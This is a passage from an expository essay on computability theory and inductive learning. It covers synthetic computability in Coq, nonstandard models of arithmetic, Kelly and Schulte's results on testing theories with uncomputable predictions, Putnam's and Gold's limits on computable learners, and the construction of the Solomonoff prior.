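Yannick Forster, Dominik Kirst and their co-workers have since built a large body of such proofs that Coq can check. Coq's logic, the calculus of inductive constructions (CIC), is unusual in not including unique choice. CT rules out excluded middle only if unique choice is also assumed, so in CIC one can add CT and still keep excluded middle. Zeng, Forster and Kirst (2024) state in *Post's Problem and The Priority Method in CIC* that the combination is consistent. One can then hold that every function is computable and that every program either halts or runs forever, even though no function gives the answer for all programs.

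The synthetic proofs need CT or an axiom like it. Kirst points out that excluded middle and unique choice together make every set decidable in the synthetic sense, where any function counts as a decision method. Without an axiom that rules this out, no set can be proved undecidable in that sense. The original halting theorem is about programs, so it needs no such axiom and holds in both classical and constructive mathematics.

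### What a classical mathematician would miss

Under CT, which rules out uncomputable functions, the claim that for every n there is a number BB(n) is false when read constructively. It would give a function that outgrows every computable one. The value of BB(5) still stands, because its proof determines whether each five-state machine halts.

Ordinary theorems about real numbers fail as well. For example, consider a running total that starts at 0 and grows by 1/4^p when program number p halts, with the programs numbered from 1. The total never decreases and never exceeds 1/3, so in classical mathematics it approaches a limit. Anyone who could compute that limit could work out which programs halt. Under CT every real number is computable, so there is no limit. Bauer mentions another consequence, that all functions on the real numbers are continuous. A function cannot jump from 0 to 1 at zero,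 for example, because computing its value might require deciding whether a number whose decimal places have all been zero so far is exactly zero.

A classical mathematician may worry more about losing the ability to compare unsolvable problems. Computability theorists rank these problems by asking whether an oracle for one would solve another. Two problems have the same Turing degree if an oracle for either would solve the other. Without a halting function, it is not obvious what a halting oracle could be. In *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions*, Forster, Kirst and Mück (2023) define an oracle as a relation between questions and correct answers, which does not require a function that supplies the answers. A computation receives the answers so far, then asks another question, gives its output or runs forever.

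Using this definition, Forster, Kirst and Mück (2024) proved constructively in *The Kleene-Post and Post's Theorem in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* that there are two problems, neither of which can be solved with an oracle for the other. They also proved Post's theorem, which connects the levels of the arithmetical hierarchy with increasingly strong halting oracles. For the second proof, they assumed excluded middle only for statements up to the level in question.

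In 1944, Emil Post asked whether any undecidable problem whose "yes" cases a program can list is strictly easier than the halting problem. Zeng constructs one in a thesis checked in Coq and shows that LPO is enough classical logic to do so. In *Constructive and Synthetic Reducibility Degrees*, Forster and Jahn (2023) answer the same question for two stricter ways of comparing problems without any classical axioms, not even Markov's principle. Forster (2025) gives an overview of work that now extends beyond degrees to incompleteness results such as Löb's theorem.

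So one can rank unsolvable problems without assuming that a halting function exists. A classical mathematician can object that "the halting set" just means a property that every program definitely has or lacks, so the uncomputable object has been assumed after all. This is a fair description where excluded middle is among the assumptions. The objection does not affect the halting theorem, which RCA0 proves without assuming a halting set. The theory of degrees does need some way to talk about uncomputable things, because it compares them.

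### Proving that something is computable

One can prove that a function is computable by giving a single program and showing that it always halts with the right value. This can be difficult because there is no general test for whether a program halts on every input. But a proof that a function is uncomputable must show that every program fails to compute it, which requires knowing what counts as a program.

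Hilbert's tenth problem illustrates the difference. When David Hilbert posed it in 1900, nobody had an exact definition of a method. Mathematicians could have recognised a working method without such a definition, but to prove that no method exists, they needed the definitions developed in the 1930s. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970. Such a proof has to cover all programs, including partial ones, but it comes no closer than that to reasoning about the uncomputable.

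Some functions, like the one that depends on Goldbach's conjecture, are computable even though nobody knows which program computes them. That function had only two candidate programs, but others can have infinitely many. Let f(n) be 1 if the decimal digits of π contain n consecutive 7s, and 0 otherwise. If π contains runs of 7s of every length, f is always 1. If not, there is a longest run, and f is 1 up to its length and 0 beyond it. Each of these possibilities has a simple program, and one of the programs must compute f, but nobody knows which.

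This also happens with functions that mathematicians care about. A graph, which is a network of points and lines, is called knotless if it can be placed in space so that none of its closed loops forms a knot. Deleting a line from a knotless graph, or shrinking a line to a point, leaves it knotless. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that every property preserved by these two operations has a finite list of forbidden graphs, such that a graph has the property exactly when no series of deletions and shrinkings turns it into one on the list. A program can check for each forbidden graph, so some program tests whether a graph is knotless. But the theorem does not provide the list, and nobody has a complete one.

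A constructive mathematician would not accept the argument about π, because it assumes that there either is or is not a longest run. The usual textbook example of such an argument shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example, and if not, raising it to the power √2 gives 2. The argument does not show which case holds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a constructive alternative, √2 raised to the power log₂ 9, which equals 3. No similar alternative is currently available for f. If f described the weather, an agent that reasoned classically would know that the right hypothesis was computable, but it would not know which program to use for its forecasts.

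### What "finitely many steps" means

The halting proof does not address a deeper version of the thesis. A program halts if it stops after finitely many steps, and all of computability theory depends on what "finitely" means. The axioms of a first-order theory cannot fix that meaning. First-order logic can express claims about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers. It is the logic of ZF and of Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

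To see why, we can add to PA a new name c and the endless list of claims c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy PA along with any finite selection of these claims, provided c is given a large enough value. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, some structure must then satisfy PA and all the claims together. This structure, called a nonstandard model of PA, contains an element c that is larger than every ordinary number. It also contains c − 1, c − 2 and so on, and counting down from c never reaches an ordinary number.

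In such a model a program can "halt" at a step that no real machine ever reaches. Yudkowsky's dialogue *Second-Order Logic* uses the example of a machine that searches for a contradiction in PA, the counterpart of the one that searches for a contradiction in ZF. If PA is consistent, the machine runs forever but PA cannot prove it, so PA plus the claim that the machine halts is also consistent. Every consistent first-order theory has a model, so there is a model of PA in which the machine halts. It halts there at a nonstandard step, because for each ordinary step PA proves that the machine is still running.

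Better axioms don't solve the problem. Suppose a program could list the axioms of a true theory that proved, for every program that runs forever, that it never halts. One could then determine whether any given program halts by running it while searching for a proof that it never does. The halting theorem rules this out. So for every true theory whose axioms a program can list, there is a program that runs forever but "halts" in some model of the theory.

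If nonstandard steps counted, nearly everything would be computable. The logician Joel David Hamkins has described a single program that can compute any function, given the right model of PA. The program searches for a proof in PA that its own outputs do not match some finite table, and if it finds one, it outputs the values in that table. Its outputs would then match the table, and PA would prove that too, so PA would be inconsistent. If PA is consistent, therefore, no such proof exists, so the program runs forever on every input and PA cannot rule out any finite table. By compactness, for every infinite table, including that of the halting function, there is a model of PA in which the program's outputs match the table on all ordinary inputs.

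Second-order logic, which can express claims about all properties of numbers, does single out the ordinary numbers. Its induction axiom states that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The property of being an ordinary number meets both conditions, so there are no nonstandard numbers.

One speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue objects that no program can derive all the consequences of second-order axioms. Whatever people can prove from them, they could also prove in a first-order theory about numbers and collections of numbers, which has nonstandard models too. The other speaker replies that he expects never to see a real machine find a contradiction in PA, and that this is a belief about physical time. The first points out that ZF justifies the same expectation, because it proves PA consistent. But people who trust ZF also expect never to see a contradiction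 in ZF, and ZF cannot prove its own consistency. Any theory offered to explain such expectations leaves at least one of them unexplained.

By Tennenbaum's theorem, no program can add or multiply in a countable nonstandard model of PA, so the ordinary numbers are the only countable model with computable addition. *An Analysis of Tennenbaum's Theorem in Constructive Type Theory* (2023) proves the theorem synthetically, so it does not have to mention whether addition is computable. Using the theorem to define "finite" is circular, however, because a program computes addition only if it halts after finitely many steps. Anyone who doubts that "finite" has a fixed meaning will have the same doubt about "computable".

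But the argument for doubting that "finite" has a definite meaning relies on that concept. A formula is a finite string of symbols, a proof is a finite list of formulas, and a program is a finite text. Anyone who argues that no first-order theory captures "finite" has already used the concept to explain what a theory is, so they cannot conclude that it has no definite meaning.

A more cautious conclusion is that what people mean by "finite" goes beyond any axioms that a program could list. This is plausible, although the dialogue doesn't settle whether a reasoner with this further understanding would behave differently from one who simply believed in set theory. In either case, it gives little support to the idea that computability depends on something uncomputable. Programs can add and multiply ordinary numbers, but they can't do either in countable nonstandard models. The set of all truths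 about the ordinary numbers is uncomputable.

The models also give the same result for every program that really halts, since PA can prove that it halts by working through the run step by step. They differ only on programs that run forever. One can therefore run programs and notice when they stop without settling what "finite" means, but claims that a program never halts, or that it halts on every input, depend on that meaning. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, one reader objected that "this machine never halts" is not a prediction, because nobody could observe a machine running forever. Another replied that it compactly states infinitely many predictions, one for each step, each of which can be tested.

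## Can observation show whether a process is computable?

One can test the claim that a machine never halts by running it step by step, but observing a source of data step by step cannot test the claim that it is computable. Suppose an instrument records a 0 or a 1 every day, forever. Some program prints whatever it has recorded so far, but the record might continue in a way that no program could print. Whichever digit the instrument records tomorrow, the full sequence could still be computable or uncomputable.

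Observation could still be useful. Scientists often accept conclusions that no finite amount of data could prove, and revise them when later data contradict them. A method that worked this way might be guaranteed to settle on the right answer about computability, even if nobody could tell when it had. Whether such a method exists depends on what counts as settling on an answer and on whether the inquirer can do more than a program can.

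### Four standards for a test

A data stream is an endless sequence of observations, which we can code as whole numbers. An empirical hypothesis is a claim whose truth depends only on the data stream. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Learning Theory*, the hypothesis that everything has some property is correct for a stream exactly when no counterexample appears in it. After each new observation, a method takes all the observations so far and outputs "yes", "no" or "?".

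Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, define several standards that such a method can meet. The examples here are for streams of 0s and 1s:

| Standard | What the method does | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify with certainty | Outputs "?" until it outputs "yes", which it does exactly when the hypothesis is true | A 1 appears | Σ1 |
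| Refute with certainty | Outputs "?" until it outputs "no", which it does exactly when the hypothesis is false | No 1 ever appears | Π1 |
| Verify in the limit | Settles on "yes" for good exactly when the hypothesis is true | Only finitely many 1s appear | Σ2 |
| Refute in the limit | Settles on "no" for good exactly when the hypothesis is false | Infinitely many 1s appear | Π2 |

Deciding a hypothesis, with certainty or in the limit, means both verifying and refuting it to that standard. All the standards require a method to succeed on every possible stream, because otherwise it could pass by always giving the answer that happens to be right, without reading any data.

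A program can meet a standard for a given hypothesis exactly when the hypothesis belongs to the level shown in the last column. E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam published this correspondence separately in 1965. Carnegie Mellon University's *Learning Theory and Belief Revision* credits them with creating computational learning theory.

Verification in the limit shows why the correspondence holds. A Σ2 hypothesis has the form "there is a number n such that, for every m, a fixed check on n, m and the data succeeds". "Only finitely many 1s appear" has this form, with n as a day after which there are no more 1s. A program can start with n = 0 and move to the next number whenever a check fails, outputting "no" when it moves and "yes" otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, the program eventually reaches a number for which no check fails, and outputs "yes" from then on. If it is false, the program outputs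 "no" infinitely often. Conversely, if some program verifies a hypothesis in the limit, the hypothesis is true exactly when there is a stage such that the program outputs "yes" at every later stage, which is a Σ2 condition.

The same correspondence holds for questions about programs, except that the method computes for longer instead of receiving more data. Totality is a Π2 property, so a program can refute it in the limit but not verify it. In a later paper, *Uncomputability*, Kelly argues that we should treat uncomputable problems as we treat scientific induction, and accept methods that converge to the truth without indicating when they have reached it.

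### Is the stream computable?

A stream of observations is computable if some total program, given n, outputs the nth observation. A computable process can produce an uncomputable stream, as a fair coin almost certainly does. So even a proof that a stream was uncomputable would not by itself refute the physical thesis that a program can simulate every physical process.

No method can prove from a finite record that a stream is computable, or that it is not. If the record so far is 0110, the stream could continue with 0s forever, and a program could print all of it by storing the first four digits and then printing 0s. The stream could also continue with the values of the halting function. No program could print that stream, because removing the first four digits would give a solution to the halting problem. Every other finite record can also be continued in either way.

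An ideal inquirer, who can use methods that no program could carry out, can verify computability in the limit. Each computable stream has a program, so all computable streams can be put in a single list c0, c1, c2, .... The inquirer finds the first stream on the list that agrees with the data and outputs "yes" until the two disagree. The inquirer then outputs "no" once and moves to the next stream that agrees with all the data so far. If the data stream is computable, it is on the list and the inquirer never moves past it, so from some point on every output is "yes". If it isn't computable, every stream on the list eventually disagrees with the data, so the inquirer outputs "no" infinitely often. By the diagonal argument, no program can print such a list, but an inquirer with a halting oracle could produce one.

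Even an ideal inquirer cannot refute computability in the limit. Suppose a method M settled on "no" exactly when the stream was uncomputable. We could then build a stream on which it fails:

1. Choose the first digit so that the stream differs from c0.
2. Add 0s until M outputs something other than "no". This must happen eventually, because a finite record followed by 0s forever is computable, and M does not settle on "no" for a computable stream.
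3. Choose the next digit so that the stream differs from c1, add 0s as before, and continue in the same way with c2, c3 and so on.

The finished stream differs from every computable stream, so it is uncomputable. But M outputs something other than "no" infinitely often, so it never settles on "no".

This is an application of the Baire category theorem. Suppose that, for each condition on a list, any finite record can be extended by finitely many observations so that the condition holds whatever is observed later. Then, by the theorem, some stream meets every condition on the list. Here the conditions are that the stream differs from each ck and that M outputs something other than "no" at least once, at least twice, and so on.

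An inquirer limited to programs cannot even verify computability in the limit. Suppose M is now a program that settles on "yes" exactly when the stream is computable. A second program could use M to build a stream as follows:

1. Start with an empty record.
2. Search through the longer records that begin with the current one until M outputs something other than "yes" on one of them.
3. Make that the current record and go back to step 2.

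The search always succeeds. If it failed, M would output "yes" on every continuation of the current record, and so would settle on "yes" for every stream that begins with that record, including uncomputable streams, for which "yes" is wrong. The second program therefore prints an endless stream. This stream is computable because a program prints it, but M does not settle on "yes" for it.

We can also describe this argument in terms of sets. For each stage n, there is a set of streams on which M outputs only "yes" from stage n onwards. Logicians call such a set effectively closed, because a program can recognise from a finite record that a stream lies outside it. If M worked, each of these sets would contain only computable streams, and every computable stream would be in at least one of them. But the second program makes its stream fall outside each set in turn, so it produces a computable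 stream that is in none of them.

The arithmetical hierarchy also shows the difficulty. The hypothesis is that there is a program such that, for every n, there is a step at which the program outputs the nth observation. This is a Σ3 claim, which has one more alternation than a program can handle in the limit. Having the list of computable streams in advance removes the extra alternation.

Kevin Kelly applies this result to psychology in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996), in a section called "The Empirical Irony of Cognitive Science". Cognitive scientists commonly assume that human behaviour is computable. If they are right, their own behaviour as investigators is computable too, so they have no method guaranteed to verify their assumption in the limit. Only investigators who could do something no program can do would have such a method, and their own behaviour would be a counterexample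 to the assumption.

The irony depends on how broad the assumption is. A program can list all the primitive recursive functions, so it can use the ideal inquirer's method to verify in the limit that a stream is primitive recursive. Learning which program generates the data is a further problem. Any behaviour that a brain could produce in a remotely feasible number of steps would be primitive recursive. A computable psychologist could therefore test the hypothesis that matters in practice, though not the broader claim that people follow some program, however long it takes to run.

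In *Review of Kevin Kelly, The Logic of Reliable Inquiry*, Suppes (1998) objects to the demand that a method succeed on every possible stream. He points out that most statisticians regard a result that holds with probability one as about as close to certainty as the real world allows. He doubts that the exceptions matter in any interesting scientific example.

This weaker standard can make the problem too easy. An agent that is sure the data come from a fair coin gives the computable streams a total probability of zero. It can ignore the data, output "no" every day, and still be right with probability one by its own estimate. A more open-minded agent might give the coin a probability of one half and divide the other half among the computable streams, with more weight on those with short programs. As it updates on the data, it will converge to the truth about computability with probability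 one. Kelly and Schulte point out that this is true of any agent that updates in the standard way, whatever its prior, for a very broad class of hypotheses.

But the open-minded agent can still go badly wrong. An uncomputable stream could be 0 every day except on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when it gives the next value of the halting function. Its first million digits contain only 20 of those values, so a short program that stores them can reproduce the whole record. The coin hypothesis gives the same record a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000, so the agent will become almost certain that the stream is computable. By Suppes's standard this failure does not count, because the agent's prior gives this stream a probability of zero. Ignoring the failure is reasonable if uncomputable data would look like coin tosses, but nobody knows whether they would.

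### Testing a box that answers halting questions

Some claims about particular uncomputable streams are easier to test than the general claim that the data are computable. Suppose someone finds a black box like Dai's, which seems to be a halting oracle. We list all pairs of a program and an input, and each day we ask the box whether the program in the next pair halts on its input. The hypothesis is that every answer the box ever gives will be correct. Exactly one stream of answers satisfies this hypothesis, and it is uncomputable.

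A box might answer only "halts" or "never halts". If it wrongly answers "never halts", we can expose the error by running the program until it stops. A wrong "halts" is harder to expose. Suppose the box answers "halts" for Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody has proved either halts or runs forever, and suppose it actually runs forever. However long we run it, we can't rule out that it will stop later. Asking the box more questions doesn't help, because the list already includes every halting question.

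A tester program can still refute the claim in the limit by the method used for totality. The tester runs all the listed programs in parallel, keeps a pointer at the earliest "halts" answer it has not yet confirmed, and outputs "yes" only when the pointer moves. If a "halts" answer is wrong, the pointer eventually stops for good, and the tester outputs only "no" after that. If a listed program halts after the box has answered that it never would, the tester also outputs "no" from then on.

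No program can do better, because Kelly and Schulte show how to turn a better tester into a halt-checker. Suppose a program could refute the claim with certainty. To find out whether the tenth program on the list halts, we would not need the box at all:

1. Write out every possible sequence of answers to the first ten questions, then to the first eleven, and so on.
2. Run the tester on each sequence and cross out those that it rejects.
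3. Stop when all the remaining sequences of some length agree on the tenth answer.

The tester never rejects the correct sequence, so the answer on which the surviving sequences agree is correct. The procedure also always stops. Each question has only two possible answers, so if sequences with a wrong tenth answer survived at every length, then by König's lemma some endless stream with that wrong answer would survive too. The tester would then have failed to refute a false claim, contrary to assumption. A similar argument shows that no program can verify the claim in the limit.

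The result changes if the box must also output the step at which a program halts. The tester can then run the program for that many steps and check whether it halts exactly then. It also keeps running the programs that the box labels as never halting. The tester, itself a program, finds any wrong answer after a finite time, so it can refute the claim with certainty. If altered to output "yes" until it finds an error, it decides the claim in the limit.

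So a program can settle on the right answer to whether the data are this particular uncomputable stream, but not to whether the data are computable. Chance could not explain a genuine oracle either, because Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that a program supplied with coin tosses has probability zero of producing any given uncomputable stream.

However, the tester's "yes" is never final. A box that has been right about a billion programs may be wrong about the next one, and it may have taken the first billion answers from a stored table. Testing also has practical limits, because nobody could check the halting times of the longest-running six-state machines by running them.

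### Theories whose predictions no program can derive

A computer can sometimes test a theory whose predictions it cannot derive, as the box that states halting times shows. Kelly and Schulte begin with an argument for the natural view that this is impossible, because a computer tests a theory by deriving its predictions and comparing them with the data. If the computer never derives some prediction, it has to guess whether the data agree with it, and the data could always turn out so that the guess is wrong. But a computer testing the box does not have to predict the box's answer. It can wait for the stated halting time, which tells it how long to run the program.

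Their main theorem, a much stronger result, describes a theory that predicts a single exact stream. A program can refute the theory with certainty if it is wrong. But the theory's predictions lie beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, so an oracle for any one level would not be enough to derive them all.

The stream in effect labels each statement of arithmetic true or false. The tester cannot work out every correct label, but it can check simple statements, such as 2 + 2 = 5, by calculation, and it can compare labels with each other. A statement that some number has a property is true exactly when at least one number has it. So if the stream labels such a statement false but labels the statement that 17 has the property true, the tester has found an error.

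If the stream wrongly reports that at least one number has the property, no single report about a particular number contradicts this. The stream must therefore also supply the smallest number that has the property, just as the box had to supply a halting time. The tester can then look up the reports for that number and the smaller ones. Only the stream of true reports passes all these checks.

The tester may be unable to reject a false report from day 5 until a conflicting report arrives on day 5,000. A tester that rejected every error immediately, and never rejected a correct observation, could also be used to make predictions, because we could offer it each possible next observation in turn until it accepted one. Kelly and Schulte prove that any computable tester for their theory must therefore reject some errors late.

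An agent that updates by the standard rules of probability must give a theory probability zero as soon as the data contradict it, even if no program can recognise the contradiction. So no such agent with arithmetically definable probabilities can converge to the truth about this theory on every stream, although an ordinary program can. Suppes would presumably not object, since the agent's own prior still gives probability one to its converging.

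When a testable theory predicts exactly one stream, how uncomputable its predictions can be depends on how many values each observation can take and how a program can test the theory. If each observation can take only finitely many values, the predictions are computable whenever a program can refute the theory with certainty or verify it in the limit, as the method of crossing out sequences shows. If a program can only refute the theory in the limit, the predictions can lie outside the arithmetical hierarchy. If each observation can take infinitely many values, this can happen even when a program can refute the theory with certainty.

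Other theories leave some observations open, or predict them only after certain data have come in. The question is then whether a program can tell, from the data so far, that the theory predicts a particular later observation. Kelly and Schulte work out the most that we can guarantee in each case:

| What a program can do with the theory | What a program can do with a claimed prediction, if each observation has finitely many possible values | The same, if there are infinitely many values |
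|---|---|---|
| Decide it with certainty | Decide it with certainty | Refute it with certainty |
| Verify it with certainty | Refute it with certainty | Refute it with certainty |
| Refute it with certainty | Verify it with certainty | No guarantee |
| Decide it in the limit | Refute it in the limit | No guarantee |
| Verify it in the limit | Refute it in the limit | No guarantee |
| Refute it in the limit | No guarantee | No guarantee |

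A claimed prediction here is a claim that the theory predicts a particular observation. Refuting the claim means showing that the theory does not predict the observation, whether or not the observation occurs.

The number of possible values matters for the halting box as well. A real box must print each halting time digit by digit, and a digit has only ten possible values. Given a program that never halts, a faulty box could start printing a halting time and never finish. The tester would never find an error, because at any point the number might still end. So a program can refute the claim with certainty only if we already know that the box finishes every answer.

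A theory whose predictions are easy to derive may still be untestable. The hypothesis that the data are computable predicts no particular observation, so there is nothing to derive, yet no program can verify or refute it even in the limit. Kelly and Schulte prove more generally that theories with trivial predictions can be arbitrarily hard to test. They leave open whether any theory of scientific interest resembles the one in their theorem.

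### Uncomputable numbers in physics

Physics offers a possible example. In *Computability and Physical Theories*, written in 1986, Geroch and Hartle (2018) ask what would happen if a physical theory predicted an uncomputable number.

They call a number measurable if a technician could follow a finite set of instructions, starting from unprepared raw materials, and obtain the number to any requested accuracy. For example, π is measurable because the technician could make a metal disk and divide its circumference by its diameter. The ratio between the lengths of two carefully prepared rods does not count, because one could prepare rods with any ratio. Measurability also depends on a theory, because no finite series of experiments can show that ever finer measurements would converge on a single number.

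Every computable number is measurable, because a technician could build a computer and run the right program. Geroch and Hartle argue that in familiar theories, every measurable number whose value the theory specifies is also computable. These theories use differential equations, which a computer can solve to any desired accuracy. The fine-structure constant, which measures the strength of electromagnetism, is not a counterexample, because the theory does not specify its value, which has to be measured.

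Suppose a theory predicts that some measurable number equals K, whose nth digit in base 3 is 1 if the nth program on the list halts on its input, and 0 otherwise. A program can print larger and larger fractions that approach K, but we can never tell from them how close they are. If a measured value is too low, the fractions will eventually exceed it by more than the measurement error. If it is too high, they never will, but we can't rule that out from the fractions so far, because more programs might still halt and raise them. A measurement to a fixed number of digits has only finitely many possible results, so the argument about the yes-or-no box applies too. A program can refute the prediction in the limit, but not with certainty.

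Geroch and Hartle believe that physicists could still test such a theory to any accuracy. No single method would be enough, and each new level of accuracy might require new ideas, but they call this "merely an inconvenience". That seems too optimistic, because knowing the first n digits of K requires knowing which of the first n programs halt. Eventually the list includes a program like the 215-state machine, and the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether it halts. To derive that program's digit, physicists would need new axioms as well as new techniques, and would have to decide which axioms to trust.

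They might instead use the measurement as evidence about the mathematics. If the theory had passed every earlier test, a measured digit of 0 would be a reason to believe that the program never halts. But that measurement could not then be an independent test of the theory.

Quantum gravity might provide a real theory with this feature. In one approach, physicists average over all possible four-dimensional geometries, including every topology, or overall shape. They can approximate an average by building shapes out of simplices, the four-dimensional counterparts of triangles, with more and more corner points. If they count each shape only once, a computer has to recognise when two constructions give the same shape, which no program can do for all four-dimensional shapes.

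It does not follow that the averages are uncomputable. Geroch and Hartle give an example of a number that is computable, although computing it seems to require solving the halting problem. The number is the sum of 1/(3^n × L(n)) over all n, where L(n) is the number of steps that the nth program takes to halt, and programs that never halt contribute nothing. A program that runs for a long time contributes very little, so one can stop it early without much error.

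Similarly, there may be a way to compute the averages without comparing shapes, or the approximations may be uncomputable but approach a computable limit. Physicists might adopt a rule that allows duplicates. It is also unclear whether the averages can be measured, since they describe an entire universe and Geroch and Hartle could not specify the instructions the technician would follow.

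## Can a computable learner handle every computable hypothesis?

Suppose nature contains nothing uncomputable, so some program generates whatever an agent will observe. An agent that is itself a program still cannot learn to predict every computable stream of observations. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by showing how to construct, for any computable predictor, a computable stream on which it fails.

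### Putnam's argument

Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher who wanted a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam said that such a rule should eventually pick up any pattern a program could generate, and that a program should be able to apply the rule. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short proof that no rule meets both conditions.

Imagine a weather forecaster, a total program that reads the record so far and predicts 1 for rain or 0 for a dry day. We can generate a stream that defeats it as follows:

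1. Run the forecaster on the record so far, which is empty at the start.
2. Add the opposite of its prediction to the record.
3. Go back to step 1.

These steps form a program, so the stream is computable, yet the forecaster is wrong about it every day. The construction closely resembles the diagonal proof for lists of functions, so an improved forecaster that predicts this stream correctly will fail on another one.

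If the forecaster gives probabilities, we add whichever digit it gives the lower probability. The resulting stream can be very simple. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that if a forecaster always gives each digit a probability of 50 per cent, and we break ties by writing 0, the stream is all 0s.

A program may be able to compute a probability to any requested accuracy but never determine whether it is exactly one half. We can avoid this problem by calculating the forecaster's probability of a 1 to within 0.1, then writing 0 if the result is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The forecaster then never gives the next digit a probability above 60 per cent. Its log-loss, which measures in bits how low a probability it gave the data, grows by at least 0.73 bits a day, while a predictor that knew the stream's program would have no loss.

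Putnam's limit is the same as the limit on lists of total programs. Say that a predictor learns a stream if it makes only finitely many wrong predictions about it. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* presents Jānis Bārzdiņš's 1972 theorem that a single total predictor can learn every stream in a collection exactly when a program can list computable streams that include the whole collection. Given the predictor, we can build the list by continuing each finite record with the predictor's own predictions. Every stream the predictor learns is on this list, because the stream matches the predictions after the last mistake. Conversely, given the list, a predictor can use the first stream on it that agrees with the data so far.

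### Predictors that sometimes give no answer

A predictor that may run forever on some records can do much better. In 1975, Kārlis Podnieks described one whose error rate falls to zero on every computable stream. Given a record of n digits, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs in parallel until one reproduces the whole record and outputs another digit. It then predicts that digit.

Suppose program number N generates the stream. After 2^N digits, program N is among the candidates, so the predictor always finds an answer. Each wrong prediction permanently rules out a program, so the predictor can make only about 20 wrong predictions in a million digits.

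This predictor runs its candidate programs side by side and uses whichever one produces an output, without ever sorting them into total and partial programs. A candidate that never halts does no harm as long as another one fits the data. This is a serious problem for the view that an agent must identify the computable hypotheses before it can use them. However, the predictor has no practical value, because it may need 2^1000 digits before it reaches program number 1,000.

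Even a partial predictor cannot learn every computable stream in the stricter sense of making only finitely many mistakes. If one could, we could search through continuations of the current record until we found one where the predictor makes a prediction, write the opposite, and repeat. The search would always succeed because the record followed by 0s forever is a computable stream, so the predictor must eventually make a prediction on it. The resulting stream would be computable, but the predictor would be wrong on it infinitely often.

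### Identifying the right program

Gold studied a more demanding task, in which the learner has to name a program that generates the data and may change its guess after each observation. The learner identifies a stream in the limit if it eventually settles on one correct program. Gold proved in 1967 that no computable learner identifies every computable function this way.

The proof again builds a stream to defeat a given learner:

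1. Start with any record and note which program the learner names.
2. Extend the record with 0s, and separately with 1s, until the learner changes its guess on one of the two extensions.
3. Keep that extension and go back to step 2.

The record followed by 0s forever and the record followed by 1s forever are different computable streams. No single program generates both, so a learner that identifies both must change its guess on at least one of them. Step 2 therefore always ends, and the result is a computable stream on which the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

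Computable learners can still identify some collections of streams that no program can list. Belot describes one example, the self-describing streams, which Bārzdiņš and other learning theorists have also used. Such a stream begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program number k generates it. A learner only has to count the 0s and name program k. Belot concedes that this looks like a coding trick. It works because the learner names program k without checking that it is total, meaning that it halts on every input. If the data only appear to be self-describing, program k may never halt.

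Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum determined in 1991 which oracles let a learner identify every computable function. The condition is the same one Jockusch found for listing the computable functions, so a halting oracle is more than enough.

The list built with time limits shows how such a learner could work. Each entry runs a program P and switches to 0s if P misses a deadline. The learner finds the first entry that agrees with the data and guesses P as long as P has met every deadline. If P misses one, the learner instead guesses an ordinary program that prints a finite table followed by 0s. Its guess settles in either case. Because the learner can revise its guess, it can supply an ordinary program for each entry, which the list could not do.

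### Building the Solomonoff prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with all programs at once, giving more weight to the shorter ones. His prior comes from a thought experiment:

1. Take a machine that can imitate every other machine. It reads its program as a string of 0s and 1s and writes its output one digit at a time, without ever erasing anything.
2. Choose each digit of the program by tossing a fair coin.
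3. Let M(x) be the probability that the output begins with the record x.
4. To predict the next digit, divide M(x1) by M(x), where x1 is the record x followed by a 1.

A particular program of 20 binary digits comes up with probability 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. In general, M(x) is the sum of 2^−length(p) over all programs p that make the machine print x, where we stop reading each program as soon as x is complete. If a 20-digit program prints 0s forever, M gives a record of a million 0s a probability of at least 1 in 2^20, compared with 1 in 2^1,000,000 for a fair coin.

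In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) interpret the coin tosses as indifference between the possible digits of a description. They illustrate this with a box that contains an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of one half, and the apple and the orange a quarter each. A code with one letter for each object gives each a probability of one third. The Solomonoff prior likewise depends on the choice of machine, so there are infinitely many Solomonoff priors.

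A program might print 011 and then loop forever without printing anything more. It adds to M(011) but not to M(0110) or M(0111), so the probabilities of the two continuations add up to less than the probability of the record 011. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. In a measure, the two probabilities would add up to exactly the probability of the record.

A more natural mixture would leave out the silent programs and include only computable measures. A computable measure assigns a probability to every finite record, without losing any probability, and a program can calculate each probability to any requested accuracy. Solomonoff also considered such a mixture. If every computable measure has positive weight, the mixture's predictions converge with probability one to the right ones whenever one of those measures generates the data.

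But no program can list all and only the computable measures. If one could, the mixture would be computable, since we could add up the weighted probabilities until the remaining weights were too small to matter. Putnam's construction would then give a computable stream on which the mixture never makes confident correct predictions. But the list would include the measure that gives this stream probability one, and that measure would have positive weight in the mixture. The mixture would therefore learn the stream, a contradiction.

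Around 1970, Leonid Levin avoided the problem by widening the class to include every lower semicomputable semimeasure, much as a list of all programs includes the partial ones. A program can approximate each of these semimeasures from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. A program can also list them, because each corresponds to a machine of the kind in Solomonoff's thought experiment. A suitably weighted mixture of all of them also belongs to the class. Sterkenburg explains that Levin's mixtures and Solomonoff's coin tosses produce the same family of priors.

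A program can approach M(x) from below by running all possible inputs in parallel and adding 2^−length(p) whenever some input p finishes printing x. It cannot determine how far the sum still is from M(x), because an input that has printed nothing for a long time may still print the next digit.

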